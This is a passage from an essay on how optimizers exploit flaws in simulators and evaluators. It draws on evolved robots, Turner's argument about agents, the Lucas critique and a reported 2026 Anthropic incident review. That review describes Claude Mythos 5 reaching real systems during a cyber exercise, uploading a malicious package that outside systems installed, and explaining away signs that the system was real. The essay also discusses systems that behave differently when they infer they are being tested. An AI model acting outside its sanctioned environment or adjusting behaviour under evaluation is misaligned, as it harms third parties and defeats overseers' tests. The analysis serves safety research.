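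*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that an AI system is more likely to exploit a model that helps train or oversee it if that model supplies its training signal, or if the system has situational awareness (roughly, knowledge of its own circumstances). Ofria's organisms had no situational awareness, but they still came to exploit his test because it decided which of them survived.

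Evolved robots needed many generations of exposure to a particular test to adapt to it. A system with situational awareness might recognize a test it had never encountered. This weakens a protection that designers of evolved robots could rely on. They could keep a second simulator out of the search and use it only for checking, and evolution could not adapt to it because it had no effect on selection. A system that infers it is being checked could change its behavior anyway.

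### Mistaking the world for a simulation

AI systems can also make the opposite error and treat the real world as a simulation. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

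These attacks were not model exploitation, because no simulator had overrated them and they did not depend on anything that works only in simulation. A robot that exploits its simulator usually fails in reality, but these attacks worked in reality, even though they should have been confined to a simulation.

The incidents bear on whether a capable system would handle the gap between a world model and the real world better than evolution did. Mythos 5 could evidently recognize evidence that a system was real. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment in its written reasoning for only 1% of its actions. It attributed 72% of the outputs to the simulation and didn't address whether the rest were real.

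Anthropic also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload, after adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model's reasoning then mentioned that possibility in about 88% of runs, up from 11%, but it acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time with or without the added signs. Explicitly telling the model that it had reached a live host on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, though in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

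What the model "believed" is uncertain. In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now thinks it should not have made such strong claims from what the models wrote, and describes their reasoning as biased toward continuing the task. It did not find a definite root cause, but suggests that training may have contributed to the bias, because many training environments are simulations and a model that assumes so is usually right.

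These results complicate testing. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models did so in 31% and 33% of runs, and only when they correctly described the situation as simulated in their reasoning. They might therefore behave better in a real system than in the test. They could also behave worse, if they behaved well in some runs only because they suspected a test.

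The networks in Jakobi's Khepera robots responded to sensor readings, so a simulator that reproduced the readings and movements closely enough would also reproduce the behavior. But if an AI system's behavior depends on whether it infers that it is in a simulation, a clue with no bearing on the task, such as an odd date on a certificate, can change what it does. The simulator would then have to be accurate in every detail the system can notice, a much higher standard than Jakobi's minimal simulations had to meet.

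### Does an agent have to search for its evaluator's errors?

So far, the optimizer has usually searched for the highest score it can find. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues against building agents that work this way in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*. Suppose an agent considers every possible plan and picks the one its evaluator rates highest. Some plans will get high ratings by fooling the evaluator, and Turner doubts that anyone can build an evaluator that no plan can fool. He concludes that the danger comes from this kind of design, and that making AI safe doesn't have to involve it.

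The alternative is an agent that cares about outcomes and uses its evaluator as a tool. A person planning a holiday wants to enjoy it. If they knew a brochure would trick them into expecting a wonderful time at a terrible hotel, they would not seek it out, even though it would produce the highest expected enjoyment when they chose. A commenter on Turner's post adds that an agent that understood the optimizer's curse would foresee the result of searching through all plans and reject that method.

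An agent that distrusts results that look too good could discount them, as Feldt did when his aircraft brakes worked perfectly almost at once. Sims's creatures could not do this, so it is a real difference between such an agent and evolved robots.

Critics reply that the search may have happened earlier, before the agent compares any plans. If an agent compares three random plans, and one plan in 10,000 exploits the evaluator, the chance that the three include an exploit is about 0.03%. But if the plans come from a network that has already trained against the same evaluator for a million trials, the first plan may be an exploit. Spieler and Behnke's planner had this structure, since its few candidate plans came from a policy that had trained inside the model.

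The critics also point out that the agent has to get its values from training. If selection favors slightly wrong values, the agent may sincerely pursue something its designers did not want, without deceiving an evaluator. Turner has answered that training makes local improvements and should not be treated as a search for the best possible score.

The evidence from evolved robots mostly supports the critics on this point. Evolution also makes local improvements, and the creatures it produced did not evaluate plans, yet they came to exploit their simulators through small mutations. Turner's argument is stronger for what an agent does after training, especially if it encounters a model that was not used in training. Even then, the agent's doubts help only if it acts on them. Mythos 5 could recognize signs that a system was real, but it usually explained them away when they interfered with its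 task.

### When people respond to the policy

People change their behavior in response to what others rely on, whereas a floor does not become more slippery because a robot's designer has relied on its grip. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that such changes in behavior make models fitted to past behavior unreliable for choosing new policies, an objection now known as the Lucas critique.

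The standard example concerns inflation and unemployment. Suppose that unexpectedly high inflation leads firms to hire more people, so that

unemployment = 5% − ½ × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose also that people have always expected inflation of 2%. An economist who fits a model to past data will find that each extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment. The model predicts that raising inflation to 6% will cut unemployment to 3%. It may do so briefly, but once people expect 6%, unemployment returns to 5% and the country is left with higher inflation.

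The economist's model could fit every past observation and still fail, because its error appears only after someone acts on it. In the notation used for robots, the true dynamics T now depend on the policy π, while the model T̂ stays the same. A policymaker who searches for the policy with the best predicted result will tend to choose one whose prediction depends heavily on the old pattern continuing, so this can be a form of model exploitation. Lucas's remedy was to model people's goals and constraints, which should change less than their habits, but this helps only if the modeled goals are accurate.

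Robots that work around people could face the same problem. Suppose workers step in front of a warehouse robot on one trip in 1,000, and it fails to stop in time in 1% of those cases. That makes one collision in 100,000 trips. If the workers learn that the robot nearly always stops, they may begin to step in front of it on one trip in 20. Collisions then become 50 times as common, at one in 2,000 trips, although the robot has not changed.

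Several remedies that work for robots are weaker here. Randomizing human behavior within the range seen before deployment would leave out the new habit. A week of real trials would probably miss it too, since people need time to learn what they can rely on. A small trial of a public policy may not change anyone's expectations. The designer has to keep measuring after deployment, as Ofria did with organisms that kept adapting to his tests.
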